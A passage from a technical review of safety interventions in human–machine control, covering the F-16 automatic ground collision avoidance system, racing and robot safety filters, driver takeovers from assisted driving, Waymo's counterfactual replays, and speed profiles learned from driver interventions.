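5. If waiting any longer would make the path hit the ground, the autopilot flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

The system measures danger by the available reaction time, which is how long the aircraft could carry on before a recovery would only just clear the ground. Over flat ground, for an aircraft diving at a constant speed *v* and angle θ with its wings already level, a 5-g pull loses a height of

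ΔH = (v²/g) · ln( (5 − cos θ) / 4 )

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the aircraft is at height *H*, the available reaction time is (H − ΔH) / (v sin θ). This table applies the formulas to a jet flying at 250 m/s, or about 490 knots.

| Dive angle | Height lost in the recovery | Height at which 0.5 s remains | Time remaining at 860 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 210 m | 272 m | 5.2 s |
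| 45° | 450 m | 539 m | 2.3 s |
| 60° | 750 m | 859 m | 0.5 s |

A system that always pulled up at 860 m would be well timed for the steepest dive, but would take control five seconds too early in the shallowest. Measuring time instead of altitude avoids this problem. The F-22 program nevertheless replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude, while keeping the automatic recovery.

### A limit based on pilots' own recoveries

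To find out when an automatic recovery would come too early, test pilots flew toward terrain under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. Their anxiety ratings afterwards helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that was aggressive and timely, meaning that it had to use much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and start with no more than 1.5 seconds of available reaction time.

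These flights resemble the Berkeley method of inferring a person's safety boundary from their interventions. The Berkeley robots turn at the supervisor's boundary so that the supervisor has no reason to intervene, whereas Auto-GCAS waits until the aircraft has passed the pilot's boundary, because an alert pilot would have pulled up by then. Amy Burns, who managed the program at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the system activates with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time.

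A warning can't meet the 1.5-second limit. Niedober and colleagues explain that even a pilot who is aware of the situation needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery. A warning that allows for this comes at least half a second too early to avoid being a nuisance, so only an automatic recovery can start late enough.

The time allowed for measurement errors also has to fit within the 1.5 seconds. Suppose the map might be wrong by 30 m. A jet diving at 30° and 250 m/s descends 30 m in 0.24 seconds, so the system can allow for the error by acting that much earlier. In a 5° descent at the same speed, the allowance takes 1.4 seconds, nearly the whole limit. Accurate maps and navigation therefore matter most when a jet approaches the ground at a shallow angle.

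The designers required the system to do no harm, not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing a nuisance above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense if nuisances lead pilots to turn the system off. If a system could prevent 98% of crashes but pilots switched it off on a fifth of flights, it would prevent about 78%, assuming the risk was the same on every flight. A system that could prevent only 90% would do better if pilots always left it on.

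### Saves and pilots' trust

Skoog counts more than 2,500 automatic recoveries during 22 years of test flying, including one in 1995 that prevented the loss of the test aircraft. The first save in regular service came in November 2014, during a steep strafing attack, and the second came less than two months later, over the Mediterranean. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports four confirmed saves by September 2016.

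The student pilot in the fourth save passed out during a turn that reached 8 g. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes the jet accelerating to supersonic speed in an inverted dive, 55 degrees nose-down, as the instructor repeatedly called for the student to recover. Airman's *Point Of Recovery* reports that the student had less than four seconds to live when the aircraft automatically rolled upright and climbed.

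This is unusually clear evidence that an intervention was necessary, because the pilot could not have recovered alone. The need is less certain in the first save, in which the pilot was conscious and helped by pulling 7 g. But if the system acted with less than 0.8 seconds available, and a pilot needs two seconds to respond, the pilot could have recovered alone only if they had already started to react. The saves do not show how often the system took over needlessly.

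In an Air Force study, *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots about their trust in the system. The pilots trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability and its manoeuvre, which was familiar from their training. A pair of converging arrows on the head-up display helped them anticipate when the system would take over.

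In a paper on the same group, Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, report that pilots said the system did not activate sooner than they would have acted themselves. This is what the designers had intended. (Koltai and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as the activation point, while Niedober and colleagues describe it as the maximum acceptable time.)

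The interviews show which features pilots considered important, but not how much each one increased their trust, because no comparison group used a version with more nuisance activations. The pilots had a median of two and a half years' experience with the system, and most of them strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers. Pilots who first encountered the system in an operational squadron might have been more sceptical.

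Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that the system was generally well received. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019) surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots and found a strong relationship between how useful they considered the system and how much they used it, though the survey can't show which caused the other.

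Too much trust could also be dangerous. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect the system to save them might fly more aggressively. The converging arrows could contribute to this because they show pilots how much closer they can get to the ground before the system acts.

### A racing filter that stays close to the driver's command

A racing driver is normally awake and trying to control the car, so a safety system has to work with someone who is still steering. In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) designed a "human-centered" filter for this situation and compared it with a basic last-resort filter, which intervenes only when the car reaches the edge of its safe set.

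Both filters use a function Q(x, u), which estimates how close the car will come to failure if it applies the command *u* in state *x* and then drives as safely as possible. Failure means leaving the track or hitting another car. In symbols,

Q(x, u) = min { g(x), max_u′ Q(x′, u′) }

where g(x) is the car's present distance from failure, x′ is the next state and u′ is the next command. The value of a state, V(x), is the highest Q available there.

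The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to estimate Q. A program drove a simulated car for more than three weeks, often starting from dangerous situations such as approaching a corner at full throttle. The network learned from 133 measurements of the car and its surroundings. Because the network rates commands directly, the filter does not need equations describing how the car moves.

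When V reaches zero, the last-resort filter replaces the driver's command with the one that has the highest Q, whatever the driver was doing. The human-centred filter uses a form of control barrier function to find the closest command that preserves enough safety:

minimise ‖u − u_driver‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

In the study γ was 0.7, so a command could use up no more than 30% of the remaining margin in one step, a thirtieth of a second. (A larger γ makes this filter more cautious, whereas in the Georgia Tech flight study it made the filter less cautious.)

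When the car in the braking example coasts at 20 m/s, its value falls by 0.67 m per step. That exceeds 30% of the margin once the margin falls below 2.2 m, so the human-centred filter starts braking 27.2 m from the wall and builds up to nine tenths of full force over about a fifth of a second. The last-resort filter starts braking at 25 m and applies full force immediately. The human-centred filter starts only 0.11 seconds earlier, so the filters differ mainly in how gradually they brake.

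If the values were exact, some command would always satisfy the condition while the car was in the safe set. But the network's values are only estimates, and searching all possible commands led to too many failures in practice. The researchers therefore had the filter test 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the safest one, and choose the one closest to the driver's that met the condition.

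### The racing study

Oh and colleagues tested the filters on 83 people, divided into three groups with similar driving experience. Everyone drove laps of a simulated Silverstone circuit against one opponent, using a real steering wheel and pedals. They drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under their group's condition and five more without help. All participants knew they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, including those who received none.

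| | No filter | Last-resort filter | Human-centred filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 29 | 29 |
| Share of time the filter intervened | – | 19.7% | 30.3% |
| Average change to the driver's command | – | 0.305 | 0.184 |

The human-centred filter significantly reduced failures compared with no filter, mostly by keeping cars on the track. It did not significantly reduce collisions. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety.

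Drivers nevertheless felt more in control with the human-centred filter than with the last-resort filter. They also found the drive smoother, and recordings of the car's movement showed less jerk, or sudden change in acceleration. They were more satisfied with the human-centred filter than with either alternative. Intervening more often therefore did not make drivers feel less in control, as long as the corrections were small and followed what they were trying to do.

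The results for trust are less clear. Drivers rated the human-centred filter as more trustworthy than the imaginary assistant rated by the group with no filter, but not significantly more trustworthy than the last-resort filter.

Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter improves safety without reducing the driver's sense of control or comfort compared with unassisted driving. The evidence on control and comfort is weaker. The unassisted group gave the highest average ratings for both, though the differences were not statistically significant. With groups of this size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller loss of control.

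Participants may also have relied too much on the filters. When the filters were switched off for the final session, average lap times got worse in both groups that had used them, while the unassisted group continued to improve. These differences were not significant either.

### Why assistance can encourage risk

*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that people drive differently when a machine protects them. In the study, 66 people each used a joystick to steer a simulated robot through a maze, both with and without a controller that changed their commands as little as safety allowed. About half used the controller first.

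The controller calculates in advance the set of states from which it can always keep the robot safe, despite disturbances within fixed limits. At each step it chooses the acceleration closest to the user's that keeps the robot in this set. The robot can pass an obstacle on any side, so the controller also has to choose a side. It represents these choices with variables that can only be 0 or 1, and takes about 2 milliseconds to solve the problem.

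No one crashed while using the controller. Participants also finished faster, even after the researchers subtracted the time lost to crashes from the unassisted runs. They reported less workload, felt safer, and were more likely to agree that the robot accurately followed their actions, even though the controller sometimes changed them.

This was partly because they took more risks. One participant described choosing a "more aggressive (and shorter) route" with the controller and slower, more conservative routes without it. This is a sensible way to save time in a maze where the controller prevents every collision, but in an F-16 it is the misuse that Lyons and colleagues worry about, because the system can't prevent every crash.

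Participants who used the controller first were later slower without it, which suggests some reliance. The study compared assistance only with no assistance, so it can't show whether gentle intervention works better than abrupt intervention. It measured trust with a single statement, "I felt safe avoiding obstacles", which is closer to perceived safety.

### Late and strong or early and gentle

The F-16 record supports intervening late and strongly, while the racing study supports small corrections that begin a little earlier. The difference makes sense given how often the systems act. A pilot may never experience an automatic recovery outside training, so a violent one is acceptable if it saves the pilot's life. The racing filters were active for 20–30% of the session, and such frequent jolts would make the car unpleasant to drive.

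Gentle intervention would also make the F-16's Auto-GCAS much more intrusive, because the system can start its recovery so late only if that recovery is aggressive. In a 30° dive at 250 m/s, a 2-g pull loses 800 m instead of 210 m, so the system would have to begin 4.7 seconds earlier, which is far outside the limit pilots set.

It also helps that the automatic recovery is the manoeuvre pilots would use themselves. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, sometimes interrupts a driver who was about to steer around the obstacle.

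The racing study does not show that acting earlier is better in itself. The human-centred filter differs from the last-resort filter both in when it starts and in how closely it follows the driver, and either could explain why people preferred it. Oh and colleagues partly separated these differences in a test with a simulated driver. With γ at zero, the filter allows any command that keeps the car in the safe set, and otherwise changes the driver's command as little as possible. Raising γ makes the filter start earlier, which made the drive smoother but changed the driver's commands more.

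Testing the filter on human drivers with γ at zero would show how much of the benefit comes from following the driver's intentions. If these drivers were as satisfied as those with γ at 0.7, designers could keep most of the benefit without intervening earlier. Otherwise, the smoother start would probably be worth the extra interference.

### Letting the user choose the timing and strength

A designer could also let each person choose. Zhang and Tron's method, for example, uses edited replays to personalise the force users feel through the controls. The force is only advisory, and the robot still follows the user's command.

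If *h* is the distance to the safety boundary, the filter behind the force requires

ḧ + k₂ḣ + k₁h ≥ 0

where ḣ and ḧ are the first and second rates of change of *h*, and k₁ and k₂ are the weights the system learns. For a drone flying straight toward a wall at a steady speed *v*, the force begins at a distance of k₂v/k₁. Closer in, it is proportional to k₂v − k₁h. The ratio of the weights therefore sets the timing, and their size sets the strength.

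At 2 m/s, weights of k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 2 make the force begin 4 m from the boundary. If both weights are 4, the force begins at 2 m but is a third stronger than with the first pair when the drone is 1 m away. Doubling both weights in either case would double the force without changing where it begins.

Users don't have to work with these numbers. They edit the strength of the force in a replay, but not its direction. The system fills in the rest of the replay with a smooth curve that returns to the original strength away from the edits. It then searches for the weights that best reproduce the edited forces.

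In a simulated drone flight, this reduced the mean squared difference between the forces and the user's preferences by 23.1% with separate weights for different types of object, and by 19.4% with a single pair of weights for all objects. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on treating objects differently. The researchers measured both figures on the flight they had used for learning, so the improvement on a new flight could be smaller.

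They also tried the method on a real drone, with an operator who wanted a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third. The learned forces matched these preferences. Turning off the force near an obstacle is reasonable when the operator knows the obstacle is there, but it could be dangerous if the system had to prevent the collision itself. An automatic override would need a safety limit that personal settings could not change.

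Zhang and Tron have not yet run a full user study. They plan to measure how much effort the edits take, how easy the method is to use and how it affects workload.

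## Drivers who take over from assisted driving

Auto-GCAS and the racing filters supervise a person. Assisted driving reverses these roles. The system controls the car's speed, steering or both, while the driver watches the road and remains responsible for safety. Drivers take over for many reasons, only some of which involve danger. Before a manufacturer can turn takeovers into a rule for the car to follow, it has to find out why drivers took over and whether the takeovers were necessary.

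### What happens around a takeover

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers from advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) by 364 drivers on real roads. Each takeover has a 20-second clip that combines video of the road with the car's speed, pedal and steering signals. The assistance disengages halfway through.

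About 60% of the clips showed planned takeovers, in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another vehicle. Sorting the clips involves some judgement. When reviewers relabelled 325 of them without seeing the original labels, 79% of the new labels matched the originals.

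In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the assistance disengaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and the order partly reflects how the software works, since pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off. The figure therefore doesn't show that drivers noticed danger before the system did.

The danger often grows for a while after the driver takes over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five.

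The drivers may still have braked hard enough. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, braking at c²/(2s) avoids a collision if the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed. But the time to collision starts to rise only when the braking exceeds c²/s, twice as much. With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, these thresholds are 0.63 and 1.25 m/s². A driver who brakes at 1 m/s² is therefore safe, but the time to collision keeps falling until the gap has shrunk to 15 m.

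### Looming and the decision to take over

An approaching object looms, meaning that it grows in the driver's view. Wang and Zhou measure looming as the closing speed divided by the gap, Λ = c/s, which is the inverse of the time to collision. They used it to describe how people brake after a takeover, by fitting a car-following model to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle:

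braking = 3.21 · v^0.74 · s^(−0.22) · Λ

Here *v* is the car's own speed in m/s, *s* is in metres, and the driver responds to the gap and looming from 0.34 seconds earlier. At a given speed and gap, doubling the looming doubles the braking. If a driver at 20 m/s is 40 m behind a vehicle travelling 5 m/s slower, looming is 0.125 per second and the model driver brakes at 1.6 m/s². If the gap is 20 m instead, the braking rises to 3.8 m/s².

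The model predicted the gap over the next five seconds with a median error of 1.34 m for drivers whose data it had not used. A standard alternative, the Intelligent Driver Model, was about as accurate, so this accuracy doesn't prove that drivers respond to looming itself.

Wang and Zhou use the model driver as a standard for judging the assistance. They go back one second in the recording, let the model driver take control in a simulation, and compare the result with what the car actually did. They use the term "excess looming" for any looming beyond what the model driver would have allowed.

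For example, suppose a car at 20 m/s is 40 m behind a vehicle travelling 1.2 m/s slower. The model driver would brake gently, at about 0.4 m/s². With that braking, looming a second later would be 0.021 per second. If the assistance doesn't brake, it is 0.031, an excess of 0.01 (ignoring the short delays in the model).

Wang and Zhou followed 1,887 episodes in which a car began to close on the vehicle ahead, 308 of which ended in disengagement within three seconds. After adjusting for closing speed and looming itself, each 0.01 increase in excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second (95% interval 11% to 31%).

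Drivers may be comparing the car's motion with what they would do themselves. This would fit McPherson's idea that supervisors treat a machine's motion as evidence of whether it has detected a danger. But adding excess looming improved predictions of disengagement only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure of what drivers would do themselves also comes from people who had just taken over, and they may brake harder than they would on an ordinary drive.

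Some drivers probably had good reason to suspect that the system had missed something. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was plainly visible on video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings can't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was at fault.

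### Modelling how dangerous a situation feels

A takeover shows only that a driver acted, not how dangerous the situation felt. *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles* (He, Happee and Wang, 2023) presents a model of this perceived danger.

The potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD) model assumes that a situation feels riskier the harder a collision would be to avoid. It first calculates which velocities would take the car off a collision course, where each vehicle stays in the same place in the other's view as they get closer. The difficulty is the smallest change, by braking, steering or both, that would bring the car to one of those velocities. The model then multiplies the difficulty by a power of the car's speed, because faster crashes are worse.

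For a vehicle straight ahead, the smallest change in velocity needed to miss it is usually sideways and roughly equals the car's width multiplied by looming. A car 2 m wide, closing at 8.3 m/s on a vehicle of the same width, needs a sideways speed of 0.33 m/s to miss it from 50 m away and about 1.6 m/s from 10 m. In this simple case, perceived risk and the braking of Wang and Zhou's model driver therefore rise in proportion to looming.

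A model based only on looming would predict that driving 5 m behind a lorry at the same speed feels perfectly safe. PCAD avoids this by accounting for possible movement of each vehicle toward the other, because the lorry could brake suddenly and control of the car is imprecise. Without this allowance, the model explained 58% of the variation in average risk ratings in one of two datasets, down from 90%.

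That dataset came from a simulator in which vehicles merged ahead of an automated car and braked. In the other, obstacles suddenly appeared in front of people who were driving manually. He and colleagues compared PCAD with three other models on both:

| Model | Merging: variation explained | Merging: typical error (0–10 scale) | Obstacles: variation explained | Obstacles: typical error (0–10 scale) |
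|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCAD | 90% | 2.25 | 90% | 2.27 |
| Regression on gap and braking | 90% | 2.18 | 38% | 3.20 |
| Probabilistic collision risk | 90% | 2.76 | 50% | 3.34 |
| Driving risk field | 67% | 2.58 | 90% | 2.17 |

PCAD was the only model that did well on both datasets, though on each one a simpler model developed from that dataset had a slightly smaller error. When the researchers fitted PCAD to each dataset separately, one of its parameters was eight times as large for the second as for the first, so an engineer would need new ratings before applying PCAD to a new situation. An error of more than two points also means that PCAD predicts average ratings much better than any one person's.

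Unlike the Berkeley model, PCAD has no term for how hard the car can brake, so it can't represent a driver who worries because they underestimate the brakes. It also predicts a rating, not the level of risk at which someone takes over.

The feeling of risk may also depend on whether a danger is growing or passing. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, who watched clips of motorway driving and rated the most dangerous moment in each. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during each event, then trained a neural network to predict it from the vehicles' motion. Signs of conflict mattered more to the network's predictions while risk was rising, and signs of stability mattered more while it was falling. A model that gives each cue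 a fixed weight may therefore fit one phase better than the other.

The shape of these curves comes partly from continuous risk ratings made in a simulator. In the merging experiment used to test PCAD, participants gave continuous ratings in a fixed pattern whatever the risk, so such ratings may be of little use for judging timing. The 2025 curves did closely match continuous ratings from nine events that the researchers had set aside, but those ratings also came from a simulator.

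### Mandatory and voluntary takeovers

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers why they intervened, which video often can't show. For a week, 17 Porsche employees commuted in cars with a system that controls speed but not steering. The system slows for curves and lower speed limits, and follows the vehicle ahead. After each intervention, the driver said the reason aloud. The drivers made 3,335 interventions in 4,334 km, or one every 1.7 minutes.

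| Reason for the intervention | Average share per driver | Common example |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Raising the set speed on a straight road |
| Traffic the system can't handle | 27.7% | Braking to give way or for a red light |
| Wrong information | 12.3% | Correcting for a vehicle the sensors missed |
| Other or unknown | 6.0% | Touching a control by accident |

A takeover is mandatory if the system was not designed for the situation, and voluntary if the system could have continued but the driver chose to step in. For this system, a takeover at a red light is mandatory, while a takeover because the driver prefers to go through a curve faster is voluntary.

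An intervention can be mandatory even when the car is not in danger. About a ninth of the interventions in the traffic category only restarted the system after a long stop. Conversely, a driver who brakes for a vehicle the sensors missed may prevent a crash in a situation the system should have handled. Missed vehicles account for about 3% of all interventions.

Preference takeovers also complicate the idea of a supervisory false positive, because most of them meet the definition even though the driver may not have seen any danger. Roughly five in six of these interventions made the car go faster. If the Berkeley estimator treated each one as a sign of alarm, its results would wrongly suggest that drivers perceive empty, straight roads as dangerous.

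Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system. Satisfaction had a correlation of −0.57 with interventions per drive in situations the system was designed for, and −0.30 with those in other situations. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers are less bothered by limits they know about. But with 17 people, the 95% intervals are about −0.82 to −0.12 and −0.68 to 0.21, so the data can't show that the two correlations differ. The data also can't show whether intervening makes drivers dissatisfied or dissatisfaction leads them to intervene more.

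Voluntary takeovers are also harder to predict. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) reports that drivers' responses varied more in voluntary takeovers than in mandatory ones, the kind most earlier research had studied.

Drivers who take over in a hurry may not have had time to judge whether they needed to, so their choice can be a poor guide to what they would prefer. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, gave people in a driving simulator advice from an automated system that was sometimes wrong. When people had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best ones, given how people rated each outcome and how accurate the system was. With less time, they consistently chose to avoid a collision, whatever the system advised.

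### Replaying the drive without the takeover

To find out whether a takeover was needed, an engineer has to estimate what would have happened without it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for test drivers who supervised Waymo's automated cars around Phoenix. They replayed each disengagement in a simulator:

1. The simulation starts with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and runs the software version that the car was using at the time.
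2. The simulator checks whether the car's new path overlaps with the recorded path of anyone else.
3. If it does, a model of how people avoid collisions replaces the other road user's recorded movements.
4. If the two still touch, the researchers estimate how severe the collision would have been.

The third step matters because other people respond to the car. Suppose a car starts to slow for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the test driver takes over to keep up speed. The vehicle behind has no reason to brake. In the replay without the takeover, the automated car slows down and the recorded vehicle would drive straight through it, whereas a real driver would probably have braked.

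Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles with test drivers in 2019. Each disengagement was replayed in simulation without the driver's intervention, and more than 99.9% of the replays showed no contact. In 27 cases, the replay showed a contact that the driver had prevented. In two others, a collision did happen, and it would have been somewhat worse if the driver had not intervened. Five of these 29 simulated contacts would probably have set off an airbag, and none would be expected to cause severe injuries.

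The 99.9% figure covers every disengagement, and only a tiny fraction of them had anything to do with safety, so it does not show that test drivers were almost always wrong to intervene. A replay without contact can also include a near miss that a sensible driver would want to prevent.

Small errors in the replays could change the result considerably. If the 99.9% figure applies to the same year, there were more than 27,000 disengagements. A simulator that wrongly cleared one in 1,000 of them would miss about 27 contacts, as many as it found.

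Such errors are likely because the model gives every road user one fixed response. Suppose a collision happens only if the driver behind takes more than 1.5 seconds to brake, and one driver in five does. If the model driver always takes 1.2 seconds, replays of ten such events show no collisions, though real drivers would have had two on average. Schwall and colleagues suggest that future replays could assign probabilities to different outcomes. The models belong to Waymo, so outsiders can't easily check them.

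Waymo used other evidence besides replays to decide whether its cars were ready. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company said that neither simulation nor real driving was enough by itself. Its robotaxis now carry passengers without a driver on board, so it can count their collisions instead of simulating those that a test driver prevented.

Replays would be useful for assisted cars because their drivers can still step in, but Wang and Zhou's 2026 analysis doesn't include any. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that their data can't establish what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. Outsiders would struggle to replay most of the clips, because about two thirds come from factory systems and the recordings don't show which vehicle the system was tracking.

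### Failures without a warning

Replays of takeovers also can't reveal the opposite error, when a driver should have taken over but didn't. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) created situations in a driving simulator that required a takeover. Their 24 participants repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at 50 km/h. Once in every automated drive, the system steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them, and the car would hit them unless the driver intervened.

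Participants drove with two kinds of automation. In shared control, the driver and the system turned the steering wheel together, and the driver could feel the system's force. In traded control, the system steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough on the wheel, after which the driver had full control. Drivers reacted sooner with shared control and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist.

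The difference in reaction time warrants some caution because the researchers defined the start of a reaction differently for each kind of control. The longer time to collision doesn't have this problem, but that difference was smaller (p = 0.03).

Slower reactions were associated with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. A driver's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to whether they will act in time. The researchers suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may make a driver feel more in charge. Complacency is another possible explanation, but it doesn't fit the finding that drivers with shared control reacted faster and tended to feel more in control.

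The experiment probably makes drivers look more alert than they would be on the road. The researchers had warned participants that the system might cause a collision, and it failed in every automated drive. A driver whose car has steered correctly for a year has much less reason to expect a failure.

### From interventions to a speed profile

If a manufacturer knows that a driver intervened out of preference, it can use the intervention to adjust the car. In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026), Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues developed an algorithm that does this for the Porsche speed system. The algorithm changes the planned speed only where the driver intervened, because earlier work had found that drivers often correct the system in a few curves but not in similar ones.

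Suppose the system starts to slow the car from 60 to 50 km/h well before a lower speed limit. The car is at 60 km/h at the 70 m mark and 54 km/h at 100 m, where the driver presses the accelerator. When the driver releases it at 160 m, the car is back at 60 km/h.

The algorithm first stretches the intervention backwards, on the assumption that the driver was already dissatisfied before they reacted. It moves each recorded position *d* to

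d′ = d − α(d_n − d)

where d_n is the end of the intervention and α is 0.5. The end stays at 160 m, but the start moves from 100 m to 70 m. The start can never move by more than the distance the car covers in 3 seconds, and the algorithm stretches interventions less near sharp curves.

This creates a jump in speed, because the stretched record starts at 54 km/h where the car was travelling at 60. The algorithm adds 6 km/h at the start and reduces this correction steadily to zero at the end. It then averages the result with the system's own plan, since people tend to overcorrect.

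| Original position | Stretched position | Driver's speed | After alignment | System's plan | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 70 m | 54 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 60 km/h |
| 130 m | 115 m | 58 km/h | 61 km/h | 51 km/h | 56 km/h |
| 160 m | 160 m | 60 km/h | 60 km/h | 50 km/h | 55 km/h |

Finally, a Savitzky-Golay filter smooths the new profile by fitting a short curve to each group of neighbouring points. On the next drive, the car slows later and more gently. If the driver changes the set speed instead of using a pedal, the algorithm copies the change without averaging.

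Stretching an intervention in proportion to its length is a rough way to correct for slow reactions. In the example, the start moves back by nearly 2 seconds. If the driver had released the accelerator after 30 m instead of 60 m, with the same reaction time, the start would have moved back only half as far. Schwager and colleagues chose the value of α by inspecting data from earlier studies. The idea of correcting the moments before an intervention comes from Expert Intervention Learning, a method for training robots.

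Unlike the Berkeley estimator, the algorithm uses each intervention in full. But it learns nothing about the driver's beliefs, so it can't predict what the driver would want on an unfamiliar road.

Averaging also doesn't limit how far the profile can move. If the driver accelerates to 60 km/h at the same place on every drive, each drive halves the difference between the planned speed there and 60, so the planned speed rises from 50 to 55, then to 57.5 and 58.75.

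### Testing the adaptive system

Schwager and colleagues tested the algorithm with 43 regular users of driver assistance in a moving simulator. The participants drove a 4.5 km rural route with the original system, intervening whenever they liked on two drives and not at all on a third. They then did the same with the adaptive system, which had already learned from their second drive. These effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics:

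| | Original system | Adaptive system | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 | d = 0.70 |
| Satisfaction with the car's speed (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 | r = 0.90 |
| Share of time using a pedal to intervene | 22.3% | 12.0% | d = 0.98 |
| Share of time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% | r = 1.00 |

Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and *r* is 1 when everyone changes in the same direction. All four effects are large or fairly large. The 95% interval for the rise in general satisfaction is 0.33 to 0.83 points. Only one participant spent more time intervening with the adaptive system, and that increase was smaller than every other participant's change.

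Part of the fall in interventions comes from how the researchers counted them. With the original system, a higher set speed counted as an intervention for as long as it applied. The adaptive system kept the setting for the next drive, when it no longer counted. Keeping the setting saves the driver some effort, but the pedal figures are a better test of whether the algorithm learned what people wanted.

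Everyone also used the original system first, because the adaptive one learned from their interventions. By the time they used the adaptive system, they knew the route and the simulator better and might have intervened less anyway. A control group that drove with the original system twice would show how much of the improvement came from practice.

Six participants were less satisfied with the adaptive system overall. Some participants preferred its speeds but rated it lower because it didn't explain them. The display might show a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of something it had learned. Schwager and colleagues warn that drivers may feel unsafe when they don't understand what the car is doing, so a system that learns their preferences can still reduce perceived safety.

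The algorithm also learned from accidental interventions, which participants found difficult and irritating to undo. On a real road, it might learn to always slow down where the driver once braked for a cyclist. The researchers propose sorting interventions by cause and learning only from those a driver repeats.

### Comfort is not evidence of safety

Even a repeated intervention can have several causes. A driver who brakes before the same bend every morning may think the car is about to leave the road, dislike being pushed sideways, or want to enjoy the view, and the pedal signal is the same in each case. The commuter study didn't separate these causes either, because its "personal preference" category could include a driver who slowed down out of fear.

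A simulator study could separate braking because of danger from braking for comfort by changing the danger but not the comfort. Drivers could take the same bend at the same speed, once with a clear view and once with a hedge blocking the view. The sideways force would be identical, but the hedge could hide a stopped vehicle. Drivers who brake only when the hedge is there are probably responding to danger, while those who brake both times may want a gentler ride. Asking drivers why they braked would be a useful check.

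The difference between comfort and safety matters most when a driver wants to go faster. In the commuter study, drivers raised the car's speed or its set speed above the legal limit on a straight road in more than a fifth of all interventions. Their comfort with the higher speed doesn't show that it was safe.

Suppose the system plans to take a bend with a 100 m radius at 60 km/h, but the driver repeatedly accelerates to 70 and the system learns that speed. The sideways acceleration rises from 2.8 to 3.8 m/s², which a dry road can easily support. If packed snow supports only 3 m/s², 60 km/h is still just within the limit, but 70 would send the car off the road. The driver's summer commutes contain no information about grip on snow. Even 500 trips through the bend without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash risk is below about 0.6% per trip.

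The Porsche algorithm learns more cautiously near sharp curves, but its formulas set no upper limit on the learned speed. A safer design would calculate that limit separately, from the road's grip, the distance the car can see and the legal speed, and use whichever is lower:

planned speed = min(learned speed, safe speed)

Takeovers made for comfort could then change the learned speed freely, but only better evidence about the car or the road could raise the safe speed. Drivers could still press the accelerator to go faster, but the car would not repeat that choice on the next drive.

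## Training robots from human interventions

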